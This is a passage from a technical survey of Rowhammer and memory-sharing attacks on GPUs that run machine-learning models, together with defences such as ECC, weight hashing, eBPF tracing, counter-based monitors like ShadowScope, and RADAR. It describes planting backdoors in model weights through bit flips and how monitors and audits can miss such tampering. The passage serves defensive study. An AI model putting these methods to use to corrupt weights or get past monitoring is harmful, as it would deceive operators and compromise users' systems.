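The four earlier attacks all relied on ECC being off, and NVIDIA's July 2025 notice recommended turning it on as the main defence. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested that advice with a much stronger attack. With ECC off, they counted between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 workstation cards.

GPUThor reports 500 to 23,500 times more bit flips than earlier attacks, but those ratios compare an A5000, the most vulnerable card, with the A6000s in earlier papers. On the A6000 alone, the increase is about 150-fold over GDDRHammer and 7,200-fold over GPUHammer. In a fairer comparison, with both methods run on the same cards, GPUThor produced 143 times as many flips as GPUHammer on the A5000 and 2,602 times as many on the A6000. The time needed to take over an A6000 with ECC off fell from almost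 22 hours to about a minute.

The table compares the five attacks. The flip counts come from Lin and colleagues, who took the earlier ones from the original papers. All the counts are for cards with ECC off. Hu and colleagues' abstract gives a higher average for GDDRHammer, 129. The ECC and IOMMU columns show the settings under which each attack had its most serious effect.

| Attack | Main cards attacked | Flips per bank on an A6000 | ECC | IOMMU | Most serious effect |
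|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 2.0 | Off | Not involved | Classifiers reduced to guessing |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 5.6 | Off | On | Root on the host |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 94.8 | Off | Off | Access to all host memory |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | 2.2 | Off | Off | Root on the host |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 14,311 | On | On | Root on the host |

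ECC fails only when several flips fall in the same 16-byte block, which becomes more likely as the number of flips grows. This is still rare. Among more than 57,000 flips on the A6000 with ECC off, Lin and colleagues found 53 blocks with two flips and none with three. When they turned ECC on and attacked four banks of the same card, they got 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it failed to recognise.

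That one error, a triple flip, was enough to gain root with both ECC and the IOMMU on. The double flips were less useful. After detecting one, the card takes about 10 milliseconds to stop its GPU kernels, which can use the corrupted data until then. Of the 94 errors, 26 were suitable for an attack, and because the time is so short, that attack worked only with the IOMMU off.

ECC still made the attack much slower. Finding usable flips took about four days with ECC on and less than a minute without it. The researchers could not turn ECC on for their other three cards, which they rented in the cloud, so all the results against ECC come from one A6000. The result against ECC and the IOMMU together comes from one group of three bits on that card. It proves that such an attack is possible, but gives little evidence of how often an attacker would find a suitable card.

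Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about GPUThor in April 2026. The company asked them to keep it confidential until 25 August, when it planned to publish a new security notice.

### ECC as a sensor

An operator can also use ECC to detect an attack, because the card counts the errors it finds. The table shows what Lin and colleagues observed on the A6000.

| Wrong bits in a 16-byte block | What ECC does | What the operator can see |
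|---|---|---|
| One | Corrects the bit, and programs continue | The count of corrected errors rises, but no log gives the location |
| Two | Detects the error, cannot correct it, and may change more bits while trying | Every program on the GPU stops, the driver logs the location, and the GPU needs a reset |
| Three | Can mistake the error for a single wrong bit and change a fourth | The count of corrected errors rises and nothing crashes |

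The last row is the most troubling, since the card reports a successful correction at the moment when it has made the data worse.

Double flips are easy to notice. Under constant attack, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and Lin and colleagues estimate that resets at this rate would keep a cloud server out of service for 5.5 hours a day. At each reset, the card replaces the damaged row with a spare. Each bank has eight spares, and a ninth uncorrectable error in the same bank flags the card as eligible for replacement as defective. In the experiment, the attack triggered this flag in less than 18 hours.

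All this looks to an operator like a card that is wearing out. The operator may well replace it, and an attacker who is still a customer can then start again on the new one. It therefore helps to check who was using the GPU before each reset and whether the errors follow that user to another card. If the errors stay with one card regardless of who uses it, an ordinary hardware fault is more likely.

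A careful attacker can avoid most of the resets. Lin and colleagues found a way to search for usable double and triple flips without setting off an uncorrectable error. The search lasts for days and still causes single flips, which should show up in the count of corrected errors, so this is the operator's best chance to detect the attack. But the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising, so an operator has to read it often and watch for sudden increases. The operator also has to store the readings on another machine, because an attacker who gains root can falsify whatever the host reports later.

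### Data-centre cards and use outside laboratories

None of these papers reports a bit flip on a GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is used in the A100, the H100 and most other large data-centre cards. GPUHammer produced none on an A100, and GPUThor produced none on an A30, which has an older version of HBM. GPUThor also produced no flips on an RTX 4090 or on several newer cards with GDDR6, including the L4 and L40. According to Tom's Hardware, researchers have not managed to compromise cards with GDDR7 either.

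These negative results do not rule out Rowhammer on the cards tested. GPUHammer covered only four banks of its A100, and GPUThor covered only one gigabyte of each additional card. The A100's memory also has error correction inside the chips, which may repair single flips before anyone can observe them. Rowhammer can also affect HBM. Lin and colleagues cite tests in which other researchers connected HBM2 chips to special equipment and flipped bits after about 20,000 activations. *GPUBreach* notes that NVIDIA's notice lists four GPU generations that may be affected, including Hopper, the H100's generation.

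Any attack later found to work on these cards will probably cause less disruption. From the A100 onwards, NVIDIA's server cards can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that ran into it, so other customers' programs keep running. This containment would not help against a triple flip, which the card does not detect as an error. It would also make an attack easier for the operator to miss, since one crashed program is less noticeable than a GPU that needs a reset.

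The Toronto group ran the GPUHammer, GPUBreach and GPUThor experiments on its own machines and on rented cloud machines. The papers document no attack on a real victim, but the group did not look for any, so this is weak evidence that nobody has tried. The code for GPUBreach and GDDRHammer is public, which makes it easier for others to repeat the attacks on vulnerable cards.

### What the defences cost

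Turning on ECC is the easiest step for anyone with a GDDR6 workstation card. On the A6000 that Lin and colleagues tested, it slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10% and reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%. ECC's extra bits take up about 6% of the memory. Not every customer can turn it on. Some cards lack ECC, and *GPUThor* used a cloud provider that did not allow customers to enable it. *GPUBreach* found two providers that left it off by default.

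Stronger codes can correct more wrong bits per block, but they need more memory and bandwidth. Refresh management is meant to prevent the flips instead. The memory controller counts the activations in each bank, and when there have been too many, it pauses further activations to give the chip time for extra refreshes. The GDDR6 standard includes this feature, but manufacturers don't have to use it. The DDR5 standard includes it too, yet Hu and colleagues cite research showing that CPUs with DDR5 don't use it. A newer, more precise method counts activations for each row separately. Nobody has yet measured the overhead of such defences on a GPU, and an operator cannot add them to a card that lacks them.

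Multi-Instance GPU and NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine, protect tenants from GPUHammer by keeping an attacker's data and a victim's in different memory banks. Tenants who take turns on a GPU can still share a bank, because one tenant's data can stay in memory during another's turn. Separating tenants is less effective against attacks on the host, because GPUBreach and GPUThor can gain root on a machine with only one user, through page tables that belong to the attacker's own program. Whether GPUBreach works under Multi-Instance GPU or confidential computing is unknown.

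NVIDIA could also change its driver to store page tables in a part of device memory away from users' data, as *GPUBreach* recommends, so that an attacker has no rows next to them. The weights would still be exposed, but turning a flipped bit into control of the host would be much harder.

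## Computers in which the CPU and GPU share memory

A discrete GPU's separate memory makes tampering harder to detect, but it might also keep attackers out. If so, computers whose CPU and GPU share memory would be easier to attack.

### A discrete GPU as a safe for secrets

In a February 2017 paper at GPGPU-10, a meeting on general-purpose GPU computing, Zhu and colleagues tested the case for separation by examining PixelVault, a system that used a discrete GPU to protect encryption keys. PixelVault stored the keys encrypted in device memory and kept the master key that unlocked them in the GPU's registers. Its designers assumed that the machine started in a trustworthy state and an attacker then took full control of it, including the operating system. They expected the master key to stay secret even then, because the GPU kernel that used it had its own processor and memory and ran without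 interruption.

PixelVault depended on several assumptions about NVIDIA's hardware, and Zhu and colleagues disproved three of them on cards from two generations. PixelVault's designers thought that nobody could replace the code of a running GPU kernel if it was small enough to fit in the instruction cache. But undocumented controls on the cards could empty the cache, and the GPU then fetched altered instructions from device memory. The designers also thought that register contents were lost when a GPU kernel ended, but a modified debugger could still read them while the same program had another GPU kernel running.

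The third belief was that a debugger could not stop a running GPU kernel unless its developer had compiled it for debugging. This was true of the CUDA version that PixelVault used, but the restriction came from the software rather than the hardware, and NVIDIA removed it in the next major version. Zhu and colleagues then used NVIDIA's own debugger to read an encryption key out of a running GPU kernel.

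They concluded that GPUs are unsuitable as secure coprocessors and do not belong in a system's trusted computing base, the set of components that must be trustworthy and correct for a security claim to hold. Manufacturers publish little about how their GPUs work and can change the details with each generation. The conclusion applies to NVIDIA cards that were not designed as secure coprocessors, whereas some newer data-centre GPUs have a confidential computing mode intended for secure processing.

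Separate memory also helped attackers hide malicious code. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues assumed an attacker who could briefly load code into the operating system's kernel. They used this access to alter the program of a small auxiliary processor on the GPU card so that the processor could read and write main memory. They found no trace of the altered program in main memory or device memory, and the only forensic tool they could find for copying device memory did not reveal it either. Starting with its Maxwell generation, NVIDIA restricted what unsigned code can do on these processors, which Zhu and colleagues expected to hinder or prevent the attack.

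### Corrupting an integrated GPU's weights from the CPU

Zhu and colleagues left integrated GPUs for future work. In an arrangement called zero-copy, the CPU and an integrated GPU use a single copy of the weights, so a program that corrupts that copy from the CPU also changes what the GPU computes.

*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) used Rowhammer in main memory to plant a backdoor in this way. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then gives an answer the attacker chose. Planting a backdoor is harder than reducing classifiers to guessing, as GPUHammer did, because the attacker has to change the right weights and preserve most of the model's accuracy.

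The experiments used an Intel Core i7-8700, a desktop processor from 2017 whose CPU and GPU shared 8 gigabytes of DDR4 memory. OpenVINO, Intel's software for running neural networks, ran three image classifiers on the GPU, each in one version with 8-bit integer weights and another with 32-bit floating-point weights. The test images came from CIFAR-10. In the table, the success rate is the share of images with the trigger that received the attacker's chosen answer.

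| Network | Weights | Bits flipped | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy on normal images after (%) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8-bit | 70 | 90.5 | 82.8 | 89.7 |
| VGG-16 | 8-bit | 319 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 90.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 8-bit | 1,513 | 90.9 | 87.3 | 84.4 |
| ResNet-20 | 32-bit | 359 | 91.3 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| VGG-16 | 32-bit | 496 | 93.3 | 85.9 | 90.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 32-bit | 1,701 | 96.1 | 85.1 | 88.7 |

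The success rate averaged 88.9%, while average accuracy on normal images fell from about 92% to 86.3%. The drop varied a lot between models. Accuracy fell by half a percentage point on the 8-bit VGG-16, which an operator could easily overlook, but by 11 points on the 32-bit ResNet-50, which should show up in any regular test.

The bit flips also contribute less to the attack than the success rates suggest. Wang and colleagues designed their backdoors with a method that *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) developed for models that run on a CPU. The trigger in *ROBBIN* was a patch covering about a tenth of the image. Even without bit flips, it made ResNet-20 give the attacker's answer for 62% of the images when the model used 8-bit weights and 49% when it used 32-bit weights. *BridgeHammer* doesn't report this baseline for its own models, but if it is similar, the bit flips account for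 less than half of the success rate on ResNet-20.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker in *BridgeHammer* runs an ordinary program on the same computer as the model and has no access to the GPU. They know which public model the server uses and which software runs it, and they can read the model file. They must first map the weak cells in that computer's memory, because these differ even between memory modules of the same type.

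The attacker must also use timing measurements to track the server's progress and pause it twice while it loads the model. During the first pause, they influence which part of physical memory will hold the chosen weights, and during the second, they flip the bits. In the tests, all the chosen weights ended up in the intended places and all the planned flips occurred.

The pauses are probably the hardest condition to meet. Linux normally lets an unprivileged program pause only processes that belong to the same user account, so a model server with its own account would be much harder to attack this way. An intruder who already shares the server's account may have simpler ways to interfere with it. Wang and colleagues report the length of the pauses only relative to the smallest model, so it is hard to judge whether an operator would notice them.

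The researchers tested the attack on one computer. They plan to examine NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which are common in robots, and AMD's Ryzen chips, but the attack may need substantial changes to work on these because their memory systems and software are different.

A discrete GPU has a private copy of the weights in its own memory, so bits that Rowhammer flips in main memory after the copy is made do not affect that copy. For this reason, Wang and colleagues consider weights on discrete GPUs, unlike those on integrated ones, safe from an attacker on the CPU. Their claim is too broad, because someone who controls the driver, or another GPU user with an attack like GPUHammer, could still change the private copy.

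### Defences for shared memory

The CPU can read the same weights as an integrated GPU, so Wang and colleagues were able to add a check that hashes the weights after the GPU has gained access to them and immediately before the first request. If the hash is wrong, the server does not run the model.

The check took 2.4 milliseconds for the 8-bit ResNet-20, which has about a quarter of a megabyte of weights, and 206 milliseconds for the 8-bit ResNet-50, which has 24 megabytes. At the ResNet-50's rate, a four-gigabyte language model would need about half a minute. That delay is tolerable once, when the server starts, but Rowhammer can flip bits at any time while the weights are in memory, so the operator has to repeat the check for as long as the server runs.

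An operator could also keep the weights out of weak memory. Roy and colleagues tested this on a Micron memory module by excluding every page in which they had been able to flip a bit. ResNet-20's accuracy on normal images returned to 91%, and the attack's success rate fell to the level that the trigger reaches without any bit flips. This defense would exclude 7% of pages on an SK Hynix module, 37% on the Micron module and 61% on a Samsung module, and few operators would give up more than half of their memory. Roy and colleagues suggest excluding only the worst pages, since their attacks used no more than 130, but an attacker might then be able to use the remaining weak pages.

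Wang and colleagues note that turning off zero-copy would give up its speed. Some risk would also remain, because an integrated GPU's separate copy would still be in the memory chips it shares with the CPU, though an attacker would need another way to influence where that copy goes.

### When GPU code can use host addresses

Damage can also spread from the GPU to the CPU. Wang and colleagues cite *Grand Pwning Unit*, a 2018 attack in which an integrated GPU's own memory accesses caused the bit flips. On discrete GPUs, a Linux feature called Heterogeneous Memory Management (HMM) has made it possible for damage to spread this way without faulty memory chips.

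Heterogeneous Memory Management (HMM) lets the CPU and GPU use the same addresses while keeping their physical memories separate. Any valid pointer on the CPU is also valid on the GPU, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Heterogeneous Memory Management (HMM)* page. According to NVIDIA's *Simplifying GPU Application Development with Heterogeneous Memory Management*, before HMM a GPU on an expansion card could not directly use memory that a program had allocated from the operating system in the ordinary way. The program had to copy the data to GPU memory or request special memory that both processors could use.

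With HMM, the host program can give a GPU kernel the address of its data. If the data is still in main memory when the GPU kernel tries to use it, the GPU reports a page fault to the driver. The driver moves the surrounding 64-kilobyte block to device memory and updates the GPU's page table, and the GPU kernel continues. NVIDIA's Grace Hopper lets programs pass addresses in the same way but supports this in hardware, using what NVIDIA's *Unified Memory* describes as a logically combined page table for the CPU and GPU.

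Heterogeneous Memory Management (HMM) makes programs easier to write, but it also gives a GPU kernel the same access to the host program's memory as the host program itself, including the return addresses and function pointers that determine what the CPU will run next. Without HMM, a GPU kernel can reach only device memory and whatever the host program has deliberately shared. The driver does not distinguish between data that the GPU kernel needs and data that only the CPU should use. An IOMMU would not help, because the driver itself carries out the transfer.

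In *GHost in the Shell*, published at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Roh and colleagues used code on a GPU to make the CPU run commands of their choice. They used a desktop computer with an RTX 4060. NVIDIA's CUDA library left information within reach of GPU code that allowed them to work out where the host program kept its data, despite address randomisation. They then overwrote a pointer in the host program to take control of the CPU. They had discovered the weakness in April 2025 and reported it to NVIDIA in June.

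The attacker first needs control of some GPU code, either through a bug such as a buffer overflow or because a service runs code that its users supply. Roh and colleagues planted an overflow in the machine-learning framework PyTorch, modelled on a known one, rather than finding a new bug. They also built the hostile GPU kernel for their Chrome attack into the browser themselves, because web pages cannot yet run CUDA code. The Chrome attack therefore shows a risk that could arise if browsers add that feature.

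The PyTorch result matters more for deployed models. Guo and colleagues had shown that an overflow in a GPU kernel can ruin a model's weights. Under HMM, the same kind of bug can let an attacker take over the whole inference program, including other users' requests, the replies and the copy of the weights in main memory. Unlike GPUBreach, this attack does not give root access unless the attacker also finds a flaw in the driver or the operating system.

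Many machines meet the conditions for HMM. NVIDIA says it requires a Linux kernel from 2023 or later (6.1.24, 6.2.11 or 6.3), NVIDIA driver version 535 or later with the open-source kernel modules, and a GPU of compute capability 7.5 or higher, which includes the RTX 2070 and everything newer. Roh and colleagues report that the driver then turns HMM on by default, so programs whose developers never intended to use it are exposed too.

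### Restoring the boundary

Roh and colleagues also built a defence called SHELL. When a developer compiles the host program, SHELL finds the data that the program passes to GPU kernels and arranges for it to be stored in separate 64-kilobyte blocks. At run time, a modified NVIDIA driver keeps a list of these blocks and moves nothing else from main memory to the GPU. The shared data needs its own blocks because the driver always moves 64 kilobytes at a time, so any private data in the same block would also reach the GPU.

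SHELL blocked all the attacks in the paper. It slowed an NVIDIA program that processes climate data by about 1%, from 3.11 to 3.14 seconds. Reserving a block of shared memory took 11% longer and handling a page fault took 12% longer, but the climate program reserved such blocks directly only three times. A program that causes page faults more often could slow down by more than 1%, and Roh and colleagues did not measure the slowdown for a neural network.

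SHELL does not fix the original bug, so an attacker can still take over the GPU kernel and change weights in device memory, but can no longer use that access to reach the host program's private data. SHELL also requires a modified driver and a recompiled host program, so a customer with closed-source software cannot apply it on its own.

The simpler remedy is to turn HMM off. Developers then have to mark shared data explicitly, but software from before 2023 does this anyway, so an operator whose model server does not rely on HMM loses little. Roh and colleagues describe explicit sharing through CUDA's older unified memory feature as secure. It is secure against their own attack, but GPUBreach used that feature, so a server that needs neither feature is safer without them. Roh and colleagues also considered running risky GPU code in a sandboxed process, which limits the damage but still lets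 the attacker take over that process.

### Auditing the copy in use

Rowhammer changes a model only in memory. The operating system has no record of the change, so it does not write the damaged page back to disk, and the backdoor disappears when the server reloads the model. Roy and colleagues point out that an auditor who loads the file from disk to look for a backdoor therefore examines a clean model. Even good detection methods fail in this case, including the three the paper names (Neural Cleanse, STRIP and PSBD), because they analyse whatever model the auditor has loaded.

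Roy and colleagues tested a CPU with three DDR4 main memory modules, so they did not measure how easily bits flip in a GPU's own memory. But their point about audits does not depend on the type of memory. It applies equally to weights that an attacker overwrites in device memory through a buffer overflow and to the altered cuBLAS instruction in GPUBreach.

Reloading can sometimes return the damaged bytes, because Linux keeps recently used parts of files in main memory and gives them to the next program that opens the file. *BridgeHammer* corrupts this kind of cached copy. A second program on the same computer might therefore read the backdoored weights from what appears to be the file on disk, while an auditor with the same file on another computer would get the clean ones. If two hashes of one file differ this way, the operator should suspect the memory before the disk.

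An audit has to examine the copy of the model that is answering requests. A restart removes both the damage and the evidence, so an operator who suspects tampering should save the contents of memory first. Recovering a model from that snapshot is a separate problem, especially when parts of the model are on a discrete GPU.

The operator can also test the running model through its answers. Measuring accuracy is inefficient when the loss is small. An operator would need more than 10,000 labelled images to tell the 8-bit VGG-16's 91.5% from its original 92.0% with reasonable confidence. A better test is to store the clean model's answers to a fixed set of images and look for any difference. If accuracy has fallen by half a percentage point, at least one answer in 200 has changed, so the chance that *n* randomly chosen images all keep their old answers is at most 0.995^*n*, or about 5% for 600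 images.

The operator has to keep the test images secret, since an attacker who knew them could design a backdoor that doesn't change the model's answers on them. The comparison also works best on the same hardware and software, because another GPU can round numbers differently and change a borderline answer. Roy and colleagues did not test their backdoors against any live monitoring.

A changed answer shows that something is wrong, but not whether the fault is in the weights, the GPU code or the launch settings. The operator has to inspect the running system to find out.

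## Monitoring a GPU from the host

Most operators already run monitoring software on the host. It can record the requests programs send to the GPU and how busy the GPU is, but it normally can't show which instructions the GPU executes or what device memory contains.

### What ordinary host tools record

A program that uses the GPU leaves traces in several layers of host software. It sets up access to the GPU through system calls, which are requests to the operating system, then calls CUDA library functions to allocate device memory and launch GPU kernels. A tool that intercepts the library calls can record the size of each allocation and the settings of each launch. NVIDIA's management library, NVML, reports each process's memory use and utilisation, and the card's power use and temperature. If error-correcting code (ECC) memory protection is on, the driver's log also lists uncorrectable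 memory errors, which Rowhammer can cause.

| Host record | What the operator learns | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| System calls to the driver | Which programs use the GPU and when they set it up | Launches that a program submits without a system call |
| CUDA library calls | Memory allocations, kernel launches and their settings | What a GPU kernel does once it starts |
| NVML readings | Utilisation, memory totals, power and temperature | Which weights or code the memory holds |
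| Driver's error log | Uncorrectable memory errors | Changes that ECC does not recognise as errors |

System call logs give an especially incomplete picture of GPU activity. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *gpu_ext* that programs can submit commands to the GPU either through system calls or by writing to memory that the driver has mapped for them. A system call log may therefore show a model server starting but none of its GPU kernel launches.

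A log of CUDA calls is more useful. In WarpGuard's example, a robot runs the wrong vision model. The log would contain the substitute model's kernel launches, so an operator who knew the expected order could notice the swap. Altered weights would not show up in the log. They would not change the running time or the memory total either, since the GPU multiplies by 3,072 as quickly as by 0.046875. GPUBreach's change to a cuBLAS instruction altered running times by less than 7%, a difference that ordinary changes in load could hide.

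### eBPF

Much security monitoring on Linux uses eBPF, which lets an administrator run small programs inside the operating system's kernel without rebuilding it. *eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms* (2026), a literature review, lists network intrusion detection and kernel integrity checks among eBPF's uses.

The administrator attaches a short program to an event, such as a system call or the start of a library function. Before the program can run, a verifier in the kernel checks that it uses memory safely and that its loops end. The kernel then compiles the program and runs it each time the event occurs. The program stores its results in tables called maps, which ordinary monitoring software can read.

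Xu, Xie and Chen (2025) used eBPF in *eACGM* to record calls to CUDA, Python, the PyTorch framework and NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. They combined these records with NVML readings and fitted a statistical model to data from a recent period, such as the past hour. The system flags any event to which the model assigns a low probability.

They tested it while training GPT-2, an early language model, on 12 A40 GPUs, and deliberately caused delays, memory errors, competition for the GPU and network faults. Its accuracy ranged from 65% for hardware faults to 85% for network faults. These figures are weaker than they look. Normal samples outnumbered faulty ones by about five to one, and if that ratio was the same for each kind of fault, a detector that labelled everything normal would be right about 83% of the time.

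The faults were not attacks, either, and most of them slowed the system down, which an attacker can often avoid. A model that learns from the past hour can also miss tampering that lasts longer than an hour, because the tampering becomes part of the data that defines normal behaviour.

### Extending eBPF into the GPU

According to Zheng and colleagues, host-based eBPF can trace commands to the GPU driver but can't observe the GPU's internal state. Their system, gpu_ext, adds about 100 lines to NVIDIA's open-source driver modules so that eBPF programs can respond to events such as page faults. It can also run eBPF programs inside GPU kernels.

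gpu_ext intercepts a GPU kernel before it runs, inserts jumps to the monitoring program into its PTX code (the intermediate form that the driver compiles) and loads the altered version. NVIDIA GPUs execute threads in groups of 32, called warps. If the monitoring program sent threads in one warp down different paths, it could slow the GPU or make it hang. A second verifier therefore rejects programs that could split a warp this way, and the monitoring program runs once per warp instead of once per thread.

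The hooks in the driver added less than 0.2% overhead when no eBPF program was attached. To test monitoring inside the GPU, the researchers ran a language model with about a billion weights on a P40, an old data-centre card, and measured the drop in tokens per second while the model processed its prompt. NVBit, in the last column, is an established tool that inserts code into compiled GPU programs.

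| What the tool records | Slowdown with gpu_ext | Slowdown with NVBit |
|---|---|---|
| When each block of threads finishes | 8% | 85% |
| How evenly the work falls on the threads | 3% | 87% |
| Delay between a launch and the start of the GPU kernel | 14% | 93% |

Records like these could help a defender notice a missing GPU kernel or an unusual number of threads. But gpu_ext is meant for managing performance, and Zheng and colleagues did not test it against attacks. They assume that the operating system's kernel, the driver, the GPU's firmware, the compiler and the administrator who loads the eBPF programs are all trustworthy. The GPU also passes its records to the host in batches, for example when a GPU kernel ends. This delay is acceptable for scheduling, but it would mean that a security alarm came only after the damage was done.

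Inserting monitoring code also changes the GPU code that a defender may want to hash. The operator would have to record the altered version as legitimate and distinguish it from one that an attacker altered by the same method.

Other recent work focuses on performance. *PASTA* (2026) describes a tool that collects GPU events in a common format so that developers can find slow code. *The Fabric Is the Cluster Driver* (2026) extends eBPF hooks to network cards and memory switches as well as GPUs. Such monitoring could matter for a model spread over several servers, because no single host handles every transfer.

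### Comparing GPU counters with a trusted run

GPUs contain performance counters, small registers that count events such as executed instructions and memory reads. Developers use them to find slow code, and *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses them to look for tampering. It records the counters while a trusted program runs and compares later runs with that reference, called a golden model. The readings are a side-channel signal, meaning they reveal something about a computation without being part of its output.

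Earlier researchers had done this mainly on simple CPUs and small embedded devices, whose programs run in much the same way each time. On a GPU, a single reference for a whole program can fail even without tampering. Suppose a program runs ten kernels, each long enough for 100 counter readings, and another program delays the second kernel by the length of 30 readings. Everything from the second kernel onwards is then 30 readings out of step with the reference. Other programs also add activity to some counters, and a different input can change how the GPU uses its memory.

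ShadowScope splits the run into segments, usually one per GPU kernel, and compares each with its own reference, so a delay between two segments affects neither comparison. To mark the boundaries, a modified host program launches a tiny extra GPU kernel before and after each real one. These markers perform a type of memory operation that is rare in the benchmark programs, so one counter jumps at each boundary. A marker can also encode the input size and launch settings, so the monitoring software can select the right reference.

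A thread on the host reads the counters through CUPTI, NVIDIA's profiling interface. To detect attacks on GPU code, it reads four counters: instructions executed, reads from global memory, writes to global memory, and the operation that the markers use. The software then calculates the correlation between the new readings and the reference readings at different time shifts and takes the highest value. A correlation above 0.8 counts as a match. ShadowScope raises an alarm only after four mismatches in a row, which reduces false alarms but could let a brief deviation pass.

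### What ShadowScope detected

The researchers chose 18 programs, including four image classifiers: CifarNet, AlexNet, SqueezeNet and ResNet-50. For each program in a test, they collected 100 reference traces, 100 normal traces and 100 traces under attack. The "mind control" attack, which Park and colleagues introduced, skips some of a network's GPU kernels. The slowdown attack abuses refresh management, a defence against Rowhammer, to block parts of the memory and delay other programs.

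| Attack | GPU | Programs | Average detection rate | Lowest detection rate | Average false-alarm rate | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Tesla V100 | 7 benchmarks | 96% | 87% | 9% | 25% |
| Mind control | Tesla V100 | 4 image classifiers | 95% | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| Rowhammer | RTX 4060 | 7 benchmarks | About 100% | 99% | 4% | 12% |
| Slowdown | RTX 4060 | 7 benchmarks | 100% | 100% | 4% | 12% |

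The worst result came from a sorting program whose GPU kernels finish so quickly that CUPTI takes fewer than 20 readings of each. With so few readings, normal variation can look like an attack. Language models, which were not among the 18 programs, could be even harder to monitor, because the amount of work changes with the conversation's length and each length may need its own reference.

Even a 2% false-alarm rate is high for a busy server. If an attack affects one run in 10,000, a monitor with the average rates for mind control would raise about 210 false alarms for every attack it caught. The monitor would be much more useful against persistent tampering. In 20 runs of a permanently altered program, it would raise about 19 alarms, compared with an average of 0.4 in 20 normal runs. An operator should watch for a rise in the alarm rate instead of reacting to each alarm, provided that false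 alarms don't cluster for some harmless reason.

Sharing the GPU makes the comparison less reliable. AlexNet's traces had an average similarity of 0.982 (where 1 means identical) when the model ran alone. The score fell to 0.953 with further copies of AlexNet running and to 0.897 alongside a simple program that adds lists of numbers. Almusaddar and colleagues acknowledge that the drop to 0.897 could lead to more false alarms, but they did not measure how many.

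The Rowhammer result covers less than the table suggests. ShadowScope recognised the rapid memory accesses that can flip bits, but the paper describes the flips only as potential. Once a weight has changed, the classifier still executes the same instructions and reads the same addresses, so its counters should match the reference. Similarly, if an attacker overwrites weights through a buffer overflow, ShadowScope might catch the run in which the overflow happens, but probably not later runs that use the damaged weights.

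ShadowScope assumes an attacker who works entirely on the GPU and cannot alter the counters or the data collected from them. This assumption fits a remote user who exploits a bug in a GPU kernel, but not an intruder who gains root and can falsify the host's readings. Operators also often disable access to the counters, since one tenant can use them to spy on another. The paper notes that CUPTI slows programs down but gives no figure for ShadowScope's overhead.

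### A version built into the GPU

Almusaddar and colleagues also designed ShadowScope+, which moves the comparison from a host program into the GPU's hardware. Each GPU processing unit gets its own set of counters. A small validator circuit adds up their readings at regular intervals and compares the totals with the reference. If the difference is too large, the circuit stops the GPU kernel and notifies the host. The hardware can take readings more often than CUPTI.

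ShadowScope+ exists only in a simulation of the GTX 480, a graphics card from 2010. It slowed six programs by an average of 4.6%, from 0.4% for a sorting program to 9.2% for CifarNet, and would increase the chip's area by about 0.03%. In the simulated attacks, it gave similarity scores below 0.1 for four altered benchmarks and detected a skipped layer in both AlexNet and CifarNet. The researchers report no false-alarm rate for this version, so it isn't clear that more frequent readings solve the problem that prompted the design.

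The design also keeps the reference readings in device memory, where buffer overflows and Rowhammer can change them. The manufacturer would have to protect that region or verify the readings before using them.

### Checking the weights directly

Counters are a poor way to find altered weights, so some researchers check the weights directly. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained on computers in many places. Each inference machine hashes new weights after downloading them and discards them if the hash is wrong.

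Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) addressed later changes with *RADAR*, which checks weights as the processor fetches them for a calculation. An attacker then has no interval between checks in which to alter the weights in main memory and use them. The method was designed for 8-bit weights, where flipping the highest bit changes a weight by 128. It adds the weights in a group to get a sum *M* and keeps two bits:

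*S*<sub>A</sub> = ⌊*M*/256⌋ mod 2 and *S*<sub>B</sub> = ⌊*M*/128⌋ mod 2.

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives the remainder after division by two. If *M* is 300, the two bits are 1 and 0. Flipping the highest bit of a weight of 5 turns it into −123 and lowers *M* to 172. The bits become 0 and 1, which no longer match the stored pair.

Two flips in opposite directions would cancel out in a plain sum. To make this hard to arrange, RADAR uses a secret key to reverse the signs of some weights before adding them, and forms each group from weights that are far apart in memory.

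Ten well-chosen bit flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from about 70% to 0.18%. RADAR detected an average of 9.6 of the ten. It then set every weight in an affected group to zero, which changes most weights only slightly because they are already close to zero. With 512 weights per group, accuracy recovered to about 61%. RADAR's stored bits took up 5.6 kilobytes, and inference took 1.8% longer on a simulated Arm CPU. The researchers did not test a GPU.

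RADAR is designed to detect changes to the highest bits of a model's weights. Changing a weight by 1 usually leaves both stored bits the same, so an attacker could make many small changes instead of a few large ones. Li and colleagues found that an attack on the second-highest bits of ResNet-20 needed about 30 flips to do as much damage as ten flips of the highest bits, and they suggest storing a third bit to detect it. The check also has to change for 16-bit floating-point weights, because the effect of a flip depends on the rest of the number. RADAR relies on an operating system that the attacker cannot corrupt and on secure storage inside the chip for the key and the correct bits.

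*SILK* (2026) applies continuous checking to chips that run language models with low-precision weights. It uses message authentication codes, which are short tags that an attacker cannot recompute without a secret key, and hides check bits in the lowest bits of the weights to reduce the extra memory traffic the tags need. SILK added 0.41% to the time the chip took to read all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, compared with 1.95% for a more conventional scheme. An operator cannot add SILK to an existing GPU because it needs its own circuits, which took up 28% more area than those of the schemes it was compared with.

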